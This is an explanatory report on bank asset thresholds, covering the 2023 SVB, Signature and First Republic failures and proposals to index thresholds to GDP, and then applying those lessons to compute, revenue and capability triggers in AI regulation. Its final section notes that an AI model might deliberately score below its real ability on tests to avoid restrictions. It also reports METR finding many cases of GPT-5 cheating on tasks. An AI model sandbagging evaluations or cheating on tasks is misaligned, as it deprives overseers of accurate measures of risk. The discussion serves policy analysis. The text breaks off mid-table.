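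The researchers ended their sample in March 2020 to avoid the pandemic, but share prices had already crashed that month and many companies had drawn on their credit lines. The main result doesn't depend on this, because it was larger (2.45 points) when they used only the four quarters on each side of the Act. They report no such check for the share-price measure of systemic risk, so that finding is weaker. Acquisitions could also inflate the main result, since a bank that buys another takes on the other bank's risks without creating new ones.

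When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in late 2016, they found no effect, so the larger banks' riskier lending had not already been growing faster than the smaller banks'. On balance, the study is decent evidence that the released banks expanded their riskier lending. It can't show whether they took too much risk, because a bank can take more risk and still be far from failing.

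### The three banks that failed

SVB lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits. When those companies raised huge sums in 2020 and 2021, the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. From March 2022 the Fed raised interest rates quickly, and older bonds with low rates lost value. By the end of 2022, the unrealised losses on SVB's bonds were larger than its capital.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). About 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which gave customers good reason to withdraw quickly. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

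Signature, a New York bank, failed two days later after a run of its own. First Republic, which made large mortgages to wealthy customers in San Francisco and elsewhere, failed on 1 May. The figures below are their total assets at the end of each year, in billions of dollars.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVB's holding company | 51 | 71 | 211 | 212 |
| Signature | 43 | 51 | 118 | 110 |
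| First Republic | 88 | 116 | 181 | 213 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, treated this growth as a warning sign in its April 2023 review. It calculated that SVB grew by 198% and Signature by 134% from 2019 to 2021, while median growth at 19 similar banks was 33%.

All three banks were well above the old $50 billion line and below the new $250 billion one, so the change could have contributed to all three failures, but their size alone doesn't show that it did. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that government reviews had found that deregulation was a key contributor to the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history.

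It is much more plausible that raising the line let more risk through at SVB than at Signature or First Republic, because those two had no holding company. Section 165 originally applied most of its requirements to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, so neither bank would have been subject to them under the 2010 thresholds either.

| | Duties in force in early 2023 | Duties under the 2010 lines |
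|---|---|---|
| SVB | Liquidity stress tests, a liquidity buffer and risk-management rules, all since July 2022; first Fed-run stress test due in 2024 | All the duties at $50 billion, beginning around 2019 |
| Signature | None of the enhanced standards | A yearly company-run stress test |
| First Republic | None of the enhanced standards | A yearly company-run stress test |

For Signature and First Republic, the wording of the original law mattered more than the dollar amount of the threshold, because a threshold that applies only to companies with a certain legal form can exclude a $200 billion bank.

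The FDIC supervised both Signature and First Republic and reviewed its own work on each. According to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports* (2023), the FDIC's chief risk officer, Marshall Gentry, led the Signature review. The review attributed the bank's failure primarily to poor management. Signature had grown quickly on uninsured deposits without adequate controls. The FDIC, which was short of examiners in New York, could have acted sooner. The First Republic review put more weight on contagion from the two earlier failures, though the bank's reliance on uninsured deposits and low-rate mortgages had made it vulnerable.

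### Would the old rules have saved SVB?

Seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first and the Fed's supervisors second, but also concluded that the Fed's response to the 2018 Act had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

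The liquidity coverage ratio illustrates why the verdict is limited. It requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. Fed staff estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of the full requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. To comply, the bank would have had to hold more cash or bonds it could sell quickly, and a shortfall might have exposed the problem earlier.

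But before the 2019 changes, the full requirement applied only to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. The review treated SVB as subject to the full requirement. Other holding companies above $50 billion had to meet only 70% of it. The same estimates imply that SVB would have held 91% of the full requirement in December and 83% in February, both above 70%, so the old $50 billion line alone would not have produced a shortfall.

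The old capital rules would have helped a little. SVB had unrealised losses of about $2.5 billion on bonds it might sell and about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured. Under the stricter version of the rules, SVB would have had to subtract the first loss, after tax, from its capital, but not the second.

Stress tests are the requirement people mention most often, and SVB would have taken several by 2023 under the 2010 thresholds. But the Fed's severe scenarios in 2022 and 2023 described deep recessions in which interest rates stayed near zero or fell back towards it. Falling rates raise the value of long-term bonds, so SVB's holdings of them, its largest risk, would have looked like a strength. Preparing for the tests each year might still have led the bank to improve its models and hire better risk staff. Also, none of these rules assumed a run nearly as large as SVB's,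 which was over $140 billion against deposits of about $173 billion at the end of 2022.

The documents show that the 2018 Act and the 2019 tailoring rule reduced SVB's duties, but it remains unclear whether the older duties would have prevented its failure. The details above suggest that the $50 billion duties alone probably would not have.

### Weaknesses that supervisors had already found

Those who reject the deregulation explanation point out that the Fed didn't need a new rule to deal with SVB. Supervisors can order a bank of any size to fix an unsafe practice, and they can restrict its growth if it doesn't. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, argued in *Modernizing financial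 regulation* that supervision was ineffective despite these findings because examiners had lost sight of the risks that could cause the bank to fail.

There is also strong evidence that management made mistakes. SVB sold its protection against rising interest rates in 2022. After it began failing its own liquidity stress tests that July, it adopted less demanding assumptions for them. In *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve found that managers had focused on short-term profit and did not understand their longer-term exposure.

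The American Action Forum accepted the review's criticism of managers and supervisors but thought inflation and the Fed's rate increases were a better third explanation for SVB's failure than the 2018 law. Higher rates caused the losses, but they don't explain why SVB failed while most banks of its size survived, since all of them faced the same rates.

SVB's former finance chief defended the bank's managers in a trial over the FDIC's claims of mismanagement, testifying that the bank had consistently received satisfactory ratings (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*). The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) found that KPMG, the outside auditor of all three failed banks, had approved their accounts weeks or even days before they collapsed.

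Weaker rules and slow supervision may both have contributed to SVB's failure. The findings show that supervisors knew about serious weaknesses and had the power to act. But supervisors have a harder time getting a bank to hold more cash when no rule requires it, so weaker rules may have made slow supervision more damaging.

The disagreement is about why the supervisors were slow. Barr's review attributed part of the delay to a change in policy under Randal Quarles, the vice chair from 2017 to 2021, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. That explanation depends largely on what staff remembered and told the reviewers, so it is much less certain than the number of findings or the date a rule began to apply.

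### Duties that arrive after the risk

SVB passed $100 billion in assets during 2020. In early 2021, the Fed moved the bank from its regional-bank team to its large-bank team. That year, SVB's average assets over four quarters put it in Category IV, the tailoring rule's lowest category. When its liquidity and risk-management duties began in July 2022, SVB had more than $200 billion in assets and had already bought the bonds that led to its failure.

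Much of this delay comes from how regulators measure size. They use a four-quarter average, which lags behind a growing bank's actual size, and the bank then has another year to comply. The table compares a bank growing at 7.7% a year, the average in the bunching study, with one growing at 72% a year, SVB's average pace from 2019 to 2021.

| | Growing 7.7% a year | Growing 72% a year |
|---|---|---|
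| Assets when the average reaches $100 billion | $103 billion | $121 billion |
| Assets when the duties begin, a year later | $111 billion | $209 billion |

The $100 billion threshold works roughly as written for the slower-growing bank, but the faster-growing bank's duties in effect begin at $209 billion. Most of the difference comes from the year allowed for compliance. If the faster-growing bank had only one quarter to comply, its duties would begin at about $139 billion.

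The $50 billion line would have avoided much of this problem for SVB, because the bank crossed it in 2017 while growing at a more ordinary rate. It would have had its liquidity tests and risk staff in place before deposits surged. A low line gives supervisors time, but it imposes the same duties on every $60 billion bank, including those that will never grow quickly.

Supervision had a similar delay. The inspector general's review (Fed OIG, 2023) included recommendations about how the Fed moves a bank from the regional team to the large-bank team. The new team had to learn about a complicated bank that was still changing. McMurray, in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, reports that some of the team's members later said SVB's own risk departments were badly short of expertise and that one area had perhaps a single person checking it. SVB did hire more people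 in late 2022.

Barr proposed that supervision tighten gradually as a bank grows, rather than suddenly at $100 billion. He also wanted supervisors to pay more attention to rapid growth and concentrated business models at banks of any size. He set out these and other changes in his cover letter to the review. Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023) describes them as a promise of more regulation as well as more supervision.

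Gradual supervision would suit a bank like SVB and shrink the notch at the threshold, but it relies on examiners' judgement. A bank can't easily predict what an examiner will ask of it at $80 billion, and SVB's examiners already had discretion but used it too slowly. An automatic rule would be harder to neglect. For example, a bank whose assets grew by more than 30% in a year could lose most of its compliance period. The rule would have to treat mergers separately, because a bank that buys a competitor can grow that much in a day.

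### The outside review

Bowman had been calling for an independent review since June 2023. According to Reuters (2026), she announced in March 2026 that the Fed had hired an outside firm, and she described the failure as one of supervision and bank management. The firm was the consultancy Starling. The Federal Reserve says on its page for the *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that staff produced the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope.

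Senators questioned Starling's independence in a June letter to Bowman, writing that the firm appeared to have close ties to Quarles, who led the 2019 rule changes, and that Bowman herself had voted for those changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Barr also had a stake in the findings of his own review, since he had been in charge of the agency's supervision since July 2022 and was arguing for stricter rules.

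Bowman presented Starling's initial findings in London on 18 September. The firm concluded that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before it failed. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reported that Starling blamed a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" in which examiners thought it safer to do nothing than to make a mistake. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide.

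Bowman said that the tailoring mandate had not caused the delays, and that Quarles had stepped down in October 2021, before the vulnerabilities were most apparent. Neither point deals with the effect of the rules themselves. The tailoring rule could have weakened SVB's liquidity and capital even if it didn't affect how quickly examiners acted. The rule also stayed in force after Quarles left, and SVB had almost finished tripling in size by then.

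The finding about risk aversion is more credible because Barr's review also describes examiners who waited for more certainty than they needed. If that habit was well established before 2018, deregulation can't have created it, though pressure from their superiors could have made it worse.

The Fed now requires examination teams to send senior officials monthly reports on concerns the teams were unsure whether to act on. That should make known problems less likely to go unresolved. But Bowman has cut the supervision division by about 30%, which could leave fewer people to find problems.

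Senator Warren called the findings an attempt to rewrite history. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the report's preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) responded that decisions by the Fed's own board had made the conditions for the failure possible.

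The Fed did not release Starling's full report in September. By early December, a draft interim report was public, based on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised SVB. Warren has also asked who authorised early access to the report for some outside experts, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*. The interviews are useful evidence about why examiners waited, but they can't show how SVB would have fared after several more years of stress tests and liquidity rules.

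## Keeping a dollar threshold up to date

A threshold fixed in dollars becomes stricter every year because banks make larger loans and take in larger deposits as prices rise and the economy grows. More of them reach the threshold without having become riskier or larger relative to the economy. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned lawmakers in prepared testimony in June that "small, low-risk banks that simply grow with the economy cross these thresholds" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*).

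The usual remedy is to index the threshold to a published statistic so that it rises automatically. Regulators have begun to index some thresholds, but by early December 2026 the Fed had not issued its proposal for the large-bank thresholds, and the $10 billion threshold for debit card fees had not changed.

### What $10 billion in 2010 equals now

The calculation is simple:

adjusted line = old line × (index now ÷ index then)

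The Dodd-Frank Act itself contains a threshold indexed to consumer prices. Some consumer-credit rules don't apply to loans above a limit that Congress initially set at $50,000. That limit will be $76,300 for 2027, about 53% higher. The same increase would raise a $10 billion asset threshold to about $15.3 billion.

Nominal GDP is the value of everything the country produces in a year at current prices, so it reflects both inflation and real growth. It grew from about $15 trillion in mid-2010 to roughly $32 trillion in 2026. The $10 billion threshold would now be about $21 billion if it had grown at the same rate.

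| Adjusted for | $10 billion line in 2026 | $50 billion line in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Consumer prices | $15 billion | $76 billion |
| Nominal GDP | $21 billion | $107 billion |

A bank that had $4.7 billion in assets in 2010 and grew as fast as nominal GDP would now have $10 billion. In the Kansas City Fed's figures, the median bank that stayed below $10 billion grew by 4.9% a year from mid-2010 to the end of 2024, almost the same rate as nominal GDP.

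If the old $50 billion threshold had been indexed to GDP since the Act passed, it would now be close to the $100 billion threshold that Congress created in 2018. But in 2018 it would have been only about $68 billion, so most of the increase to $100 billion was a change of policy.

### Prices, the economy or the banking industry

Indexing to consumer prices suits a threshold meant to spare small banks a fixed cost. If salaries and software become 50% more expensive, a bank needs about 50% more income to meet the same requirements as easily. A price index also raises the threshold more slowly, so it frees fewer banks from the rules.

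Nominal GDP is a suitable index for a threshold meant to cover banks whose failure could hurt the whole economy. Fed governor Christopher Waller, quoted in *End the static around bank asset thresholds* (Mondres, 2026), argued that a bank's systemic importance depends on "its nominal size relative to the nominal size of the U.S. economy." A $100 billion bank can do less damage to a $32 trillion economy than to a $15 trillion one.

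Regulators used both indexes in the capital proposals they published in March 2026. The factors that determine extra capital for globally important banks would follow a three-year average of nominal GDP, updated every year (Federal Reserve, 2026). Other capital thresholds would follow consumer prices. Averaging over three years keeps a short recession or a burst of inflation from moving the factors much.

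A third option is to index the threshold to the total size of the banking industry, which Mondres and Carney (2025) supported in *Toward a smarter framework for bank asset thresholds*. This would keep a bank's regulatory treatment tied to its share of the industry. A serious weakness is that if banks expand their lending too fast in a boom, the threshold rises too and frees some banks from stricter rules just as they are taking more risk. The pandemic deposits of 2020 and 2021 would also have raised the threshold.

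Mondres and Carney work for the American Bankers Association, whose members would have fewer duties if the thresholds rose. By September 2026 Mondres was arguing for indexing the thresholds to nominal GDP. Both of the association's preferred indexes have risen faster than consumer prices since 2010. The case for using GDP at the highest thresholds seems sound, but the association's interest in raising thresholds is a reason to be wary when it extends the argument to all of them.

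### Lines that have already moved

In November 2025 the FDIC adopted a rule that raised several of its thresholds to account for inflation and indexed them to future inflation. Mondres reports that these thresholds included the asset sizes at which the FDIC's audit and internal-control requirements begin.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed two larger changes. It would raise the threshold for a separate resolution plan, which covers the insured bank rather than its holding company, from $50 billion to $100 billion. It would also raise the threshold between "small" and "large" banks in its formula for deposit insurance charges from $10 billion to $30 billion. The FDIC would then adjust both thresholds for inflation, the second every four years. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*, reported that the agency would also cut insurance charges at the same time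 because its insurance fund was in good health. Both changes were still proposals in September.

That month, regulators also raised the asset limit for a longer examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, as a new housing law required. Certain banks below the limit can have a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12. Up to 188 more banks may qualify, according to Sanneh's *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (2026).

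Some of these increases are much larger than indexing would produce. Congress set the $3 billion limit in 2018, and indexing it to GDP since then would have raised it to less than $5 billion. Tripling a $10 billion line also exceeds the growth of either prices or GDP since 2010. The OCC has made a similar change internally, and its community bank supervision group now covers banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to KPMG. Economic growth explains only part of such large increases, so they need evidence that the banks between the old and new lines pose little risk.

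### The Fed's proposal

In January 2026, Bowman told California bankers that adjusting the Fed's asset thresholds by nominal GDP would be "a simple solution," according to Banking Dive. She also questioned whether a single measure of size was the best way to sort banks.

Analysts soon estimated how much this would raise the thresholds in the 2019 tailoring rule. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, an analysis by Risk.net, put the increase at 41.8%. Vivek Juneja of JPMorgan used GDP growth of 49%. The figures differ mainly because Juneja counted from the end of 2018 and Risk.net counted from 2019, when the Fed last updated the thresholds.

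In September Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the Fed's plans, that the top threshold might rise to nearly $1 trillion and the lower threshold for some requirements to nearly $150 billion. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 relayed the story in *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026) and added a figure of about $960 billion for a GDP-based top threshold.

| Line now | Raised by 41.8% | Juneja's estimate | Reuters' figures |
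|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $142 billion | $140–150 billion | About $150 billion, for some duties |
| $250 billion | $355 billion | $350–370 billion | None given |
| $700 billion | $993 billion | About $1 trillion | $960 billion to $1 trillion |

Risk.net calculated that an increase of that size would move five banks from Category III to a lighter category, and that Synchrony and Flagstar would no longer count as large banks. Flagstar, formerly called New York Community Bancorp, is the bank that had stayed below $50 billion for years. In June, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks* (Walker, 2026) listed Deutsche Bank's American business and American Express among the biggest beneficiaries.

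In a letter of 25 February 2026, thirteen Republican senators urged the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC to act together to raise the thresholds once to catch up, then adjust them automatically, with both steps based on nominal GDP. The senators also reminded the agencies that, when they issued the tailoring rule in 2019, they had promised to review the thresholds periodically and propose changes for public comment. The thresholds had not changed in the more than six years since.

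Three of Reuters' sources expected a Fed proposal by the end of 2026. The Fed was still developing one on 1 December, when Bowman testified to a House committee and gave no date for it. The proposal would cover dollar thresholds in rules that belong to the Fed alone and update them every five years, EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The restriction to the Fed's own rules could matter because the Fed shares some of the capital and liquidity rules in the tailoring framework with the OCC and the FDIC. If the Fed acted alone, a $120 billion bank might escape some requirements but remain subject to others that now start at the same size. This is probably why the senators asked for a joint change.

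### Lines that need Congress

A regulator can raise a threshold it set itself, but only Congress can raise one set by statute. The Fed set the $700 billion threshold and added the capital-planning, liquidity and reporting requirements at $100 billion. The statute requires Fed-run stress tests at $100 billion and enhanced standards at $250 billion.

| Line | Who can raise it | Position in early December 2026 |
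|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, debit fee cap | Congress | Unchanged |
| $10 billion, CFPB supervision | Congress | Unchanged |
| $10 billion, deposit insurance formula | FDIC | FDIC proposed $30 billion in June |
| $100 billion, stress tests run by the Fed | Congress | Unchanged |
| $100 billion, capital plans and liquidity duties | Fed, jointly with other agencies for shared rules | Fed still developing a proposal |
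| $250 billion, general line for enhanced standards | Congress | Unchanged |
| $700 billion, Category II | Fed, jointly with other agencies for shared rules | Fed still developing a proposal |

House Republicans have tried to change the statutory thresholds. Representative Andy Barr's TIER Act, the *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would adjust a list of thresholds for past growth in GDP. Regulators would then have to raise them again every five years, according to congress.wiki's *TIER Act of 2025*. The House Financial Services Committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full House in February 2026.

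The House later passed a broader bill, the Main Street Capital Access Act, with votes from both parties. Its sponsors had presented it in January as a way to index thresholds to nominal GDP. According to Mondres, the milder version that passed sets up a process for regulators to study and update thresholds, without prescribing one index or raising every threshold. In September, Williams (2026) reported in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* that Senator Katie Britt, who had signed the February letter, would introduce an indexing bill in the Senate. No Senate vote on either bill had been reported by early December.

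The Fed's proposal would therefore leave the most expensive duty in place for banks near $10 billion. The Fed can rewrite the fee cap, as the Eighth Circuit has ordered, but it can't change which banks the law exempts.

Before raising the interchange threshold, Congress would also have to decide whether the exemption was worth its cost to merchants in the first place. A higher interchange threshold moves money from merchants to banks, whereas a higher safety threshold saves a bank the cost of staff and systems, at little expense to anyone else if the bank is harmless. If the interchange threshold rose to $21 billion, the retail bank in the earlier example would get back about $12 million a year in fees, and merchants would pay nearly all of it. Inflation since 2010 is a weak reason for that transfer if the exemption wasn't worth its cost to begin with.

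### Releasing banks without looking at them

When a threshold rises automatically with a national statistic, some banks are no longer covered, regardless of what they have been doing. According to 证券时报, a $150 billion threshold could free Pinnacle Financial Partners and one or two other banks from some requirements, while Western Alliance and Zions could grow past $100 billion without facing the full set. Critics of bank mergers worry that higher thresholds will encourage mergers that weaken competition and make the financial system more fragile.

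SVB's failure shows how raising a threshold could do harm. In the last section's example, a bank growing by 72% a year had $209 billion in assets when the duties triggered at $100 billion began. With a $150 billion threshold and the same timetable, it would have about $314 billion when they began. If regulators also indexed the $75 billion limits on short-term funding and similar risks, which are meant to catch risky banks below the main thresholds, a 41.8% increase would loosen those limits to about $106 billion.

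Supporters of indexing reply that a fixed threshold also changes policy without a review, because it comes to cover banks that no one chose to include. They argue that indexing preserves the original decision. That is a good argument if the original number had a sound basis, but no one seems to have derived the $50 billion threshold from evidence about risk, so indexing it could preserve a poorly chosen number.

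For the duties the Fed itself sets at $100 billion, the 2018 Act would let it raise the general threshold to $150 billion and still keep a fast-growing $120 billion bank under the stricter rules, if it made the required findings about risk. Before each increase, the Fed could publish a short review of every bank that would be released. SVB's supervisors were slow to use the discretion they had, so a required review would be safer than an optional one.

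The one-time catch-up deserves more scrutiny than the later adjustments because it would raise the thresholds by 40% or more at once. If nominal GDP grew 5% a year, the later adjustments would raise them by about 28% over the following five years. A regulator could examine the banks affected by the catch-up and still make later increases automatic.

Indexing could also raise the asset size at which banks start paying fees towards the cost of supervision. According to congress.wiki, this could leave regulators with less money or shift the cost to taxpayers. Congress could avoid either outcome by changing the fee rates.

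### Planning around a moving line

A bank deciding whether to buy a competitor needs to know what the threshold will be when the purchase closes. Regulators adjust the size limits under the Community Reinvestment Act for inflation every year, and Mondres and Carney argue that annual changes make it harder for banks and supervisors to plan. They suggest an update every three years, partly because forecasts are of little use more than two years ahead.

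Longer gaps between updates bring back some of the avoidance that indexing should reduce. If GDP grows by 5% a year, a $10 billion threshold updated every five years would jump to about $12.8 billion at the first update. A bank that reached $9.9 billion a year before the jump could stop growing for that year and then have almost $3 billion of room. With yearly updates, waiting a year would give it only about $500 million more room, so it would have less reason to stop growing.

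Banks can also plan for yearly updates, since they can predict next year's threshold to within a few percent, which is probably easier than predicting their own deposits. A regulator could announce each new figure two years ahead and never lower it. Averaging over several years, as in the Fed's March proposal, would make the threshold steadier still.

Indexing the threshold wouldn't stop banks from avoiding it. An $8 billion bank growing by 7.7% a year, the average in the bunching study, would reach a fixed $10 billion threshold in about three years. If the threshold rose by 5% a year, the bank would take almost nine years to reach it, but would then face the same jump in costs as before, adjusted for growth. Fewer banks would reach the threshold in any given year, and most of those that did would be growing faster than the economy.

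Banks may cluster below $10 billion because of a rule or because managers like round numbers. Changing the threshold would help distinguish the two, since only a cluster caused by the rule should move with it. Updates every few years would suit this test better than yearly ones, because banks would have time to gather below each new threshold before it changed again.

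## What the bank evidence implies for duties triggered by AI capability

Lawmakers and AI companies now use thresholds to decide which AI models need extra safeguards. Some thresholds are based on something concrete, such as a company's revenue or the amount of computation used to train a model. Others, called capability thresholds, depend on what a model can do. The bank evidence applies fairly directly to revenue thresholds and partly to computation thresholds. Capability thresholds could be much easier to avoid than the asset thresholds were for banks, because a developer can get a low test score for a model without weakening the model.

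### The triggers in force in late 2026

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal settings. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and the developer can estimate the total before training starts.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer counts the operations itself and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also cover a model below it. Developers of covered models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents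 and keep the models secure.

California set its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and added a revenue test. According to the law firm ZwillGen, any developer above the compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risks as risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

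New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The original version covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version uses California's definition instead.

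Capability thresholds appear mainly in AI developers' own safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research.

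| Trigger | Who measures it | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 training operations | The developer | Notice within two weeks of passing the line or expecting to | Risk tests, incident reports, security |
| California: more than 10^26 training operations | The developer | Over all of a model's training, including later fine-tuning | Transparency report at release, incident reports |
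| California: more than $500 million in revenue as well | The developer's accountants | Previous calendar year | Published safety plan, catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York: the same models as California | The developer, under rules the state office can write | From 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with some differences |
| Company policy: a described ability | The developer, sometimes with outside review | The company decides, often before a release | Stronger safeguards, or no release |

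### Revenue and compute

Revenue is the closest match to bank assets. Accountants measure it under standard rules, auditors check it, and a company that wants to report less generally has to turn away customers. California also counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines by common control, as the debit fee rule does.

A revenue test also shares some weaknesses of the bank tests. A start-up with $400 million of revenue in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not face California's heavier duties until January 2028, much as Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its rules before they took effect. A large company could also finance a small developer it does not control and sell access to that developer's model, an arrangement like the one between technology firms and small card-issuing banks. Revenue also has little to do with danger, since a developer earns nothing from customers on a model it uses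 only internally.

Compute is harder to connect with a company's accounts, but a developer that wants a lower compute figure has to use fewer operations. However, using fewer operations does not necessarily make the model weaker.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these include models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in training methods. Many were well below the 10^26 threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added that an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the figure covers all stages of training.

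That is strong evidence that a 10^26 threshold can miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic had a financial reason to make training cheaper regardless of the law, so this isn't evidence that it was avoiding the threshold. Avoidance would also have achieved little. A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer under California's law, so keeping its other models below it wouldn't exempt the company from company-wide duties.

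A fixed dollar threshold only gets stricter as the economy grows, but a fixed compute threshold can become stricter or looser. Bigger training budgets push more models over it, while better methods let a model with the same abilities fall below it. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year, training a model with that ability might take 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year, 10^26 in the second, and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. The threshold would have to fall each year to keep covering that ability, whereas indexing a bank threshold raises it.

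New York's original cost test would have made this worse. A training run of 10^26 operations might take 70 million hours of chip time. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40, so a fall in chip rental prices alone would have taken the model outside the law.

A developer can also train a small model on data produced by a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model may gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. California counts the compute used for the original training run and later changes to the same model, but its definition does not mention the compute used for a different model that supplied the data. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also applied to a model distilled from a covered one if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

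### Capability scores

Even honest testers can get very different results from the same AI model, whereas accountants counting the same bank's assets should get nearly the same total.

Bank assets are measured in dollars, but AI capability has no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale for AI guarantees the same improvement for each added point, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. A rule-writer can still set a threshold at 150 points on some index, but can't easily tell whether a model at 148 is almost as dangerous as one at 150 or much less so.

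Which models a duty covers also depends on the test used to measure capability. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned Model 2, a model it was keeping for internal use. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of the earlier Mythos 5 on the company's broad capability index. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the index might understate Model 2 because the company had built it for internal work and not given it a full range of general skills. A duty triggered at 60% on the research test would apply to Model 2 but not Mythos 5, even though the two are nearly equal on the index.

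Test results also depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, for example with better instructions, more attempts or some extra training. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. If a tester allows ten attempts instead of one, the chance of seeing at least one success rises from 30% to 97%. The same model would therefore exceed a 50% threshold under the ten-attempt test but not under the one-attempt test.

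Tests with human participants have the same problem. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The measured benefit depends on how skilled the novices are, how much time they have and whether anyone has shown them how to use the model well. A developer that spends little on skilled participants, longer sessions or training will measure a smaller benefit, perhaps without intending to.

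Unlike a bank's assets, an AI model might also affect its own measurement. It might perform below its real ability during a test, either as a side effect of training or because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that a review of the model's written reasoning suggested it was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, but METR also found many cases of it cheating on tasks. The report warns that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

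Developers are also running out of tests that can show a model is below a capability threshold. They have often used a low score on a difficult test as evidence, but a test can't provide that evidence once every new model scores near 100%. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) argued early in the year that models were approaching the top of even METR's set of long tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had also found that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

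Finally, a bank's total assets on a given date don't change afterward, but a model can pass a capability threshold after its developer has finished training it. Someone may find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, making it possible to use abilities that the first tests missed.

### A measure that costs almost nothing to change

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

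Pretraining loss looks more like a bank's asset total than most capability scores do, because it is a single number that developers already calculate. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this number doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results. The scores below are on Anthropic's index, which combines many tests.

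| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
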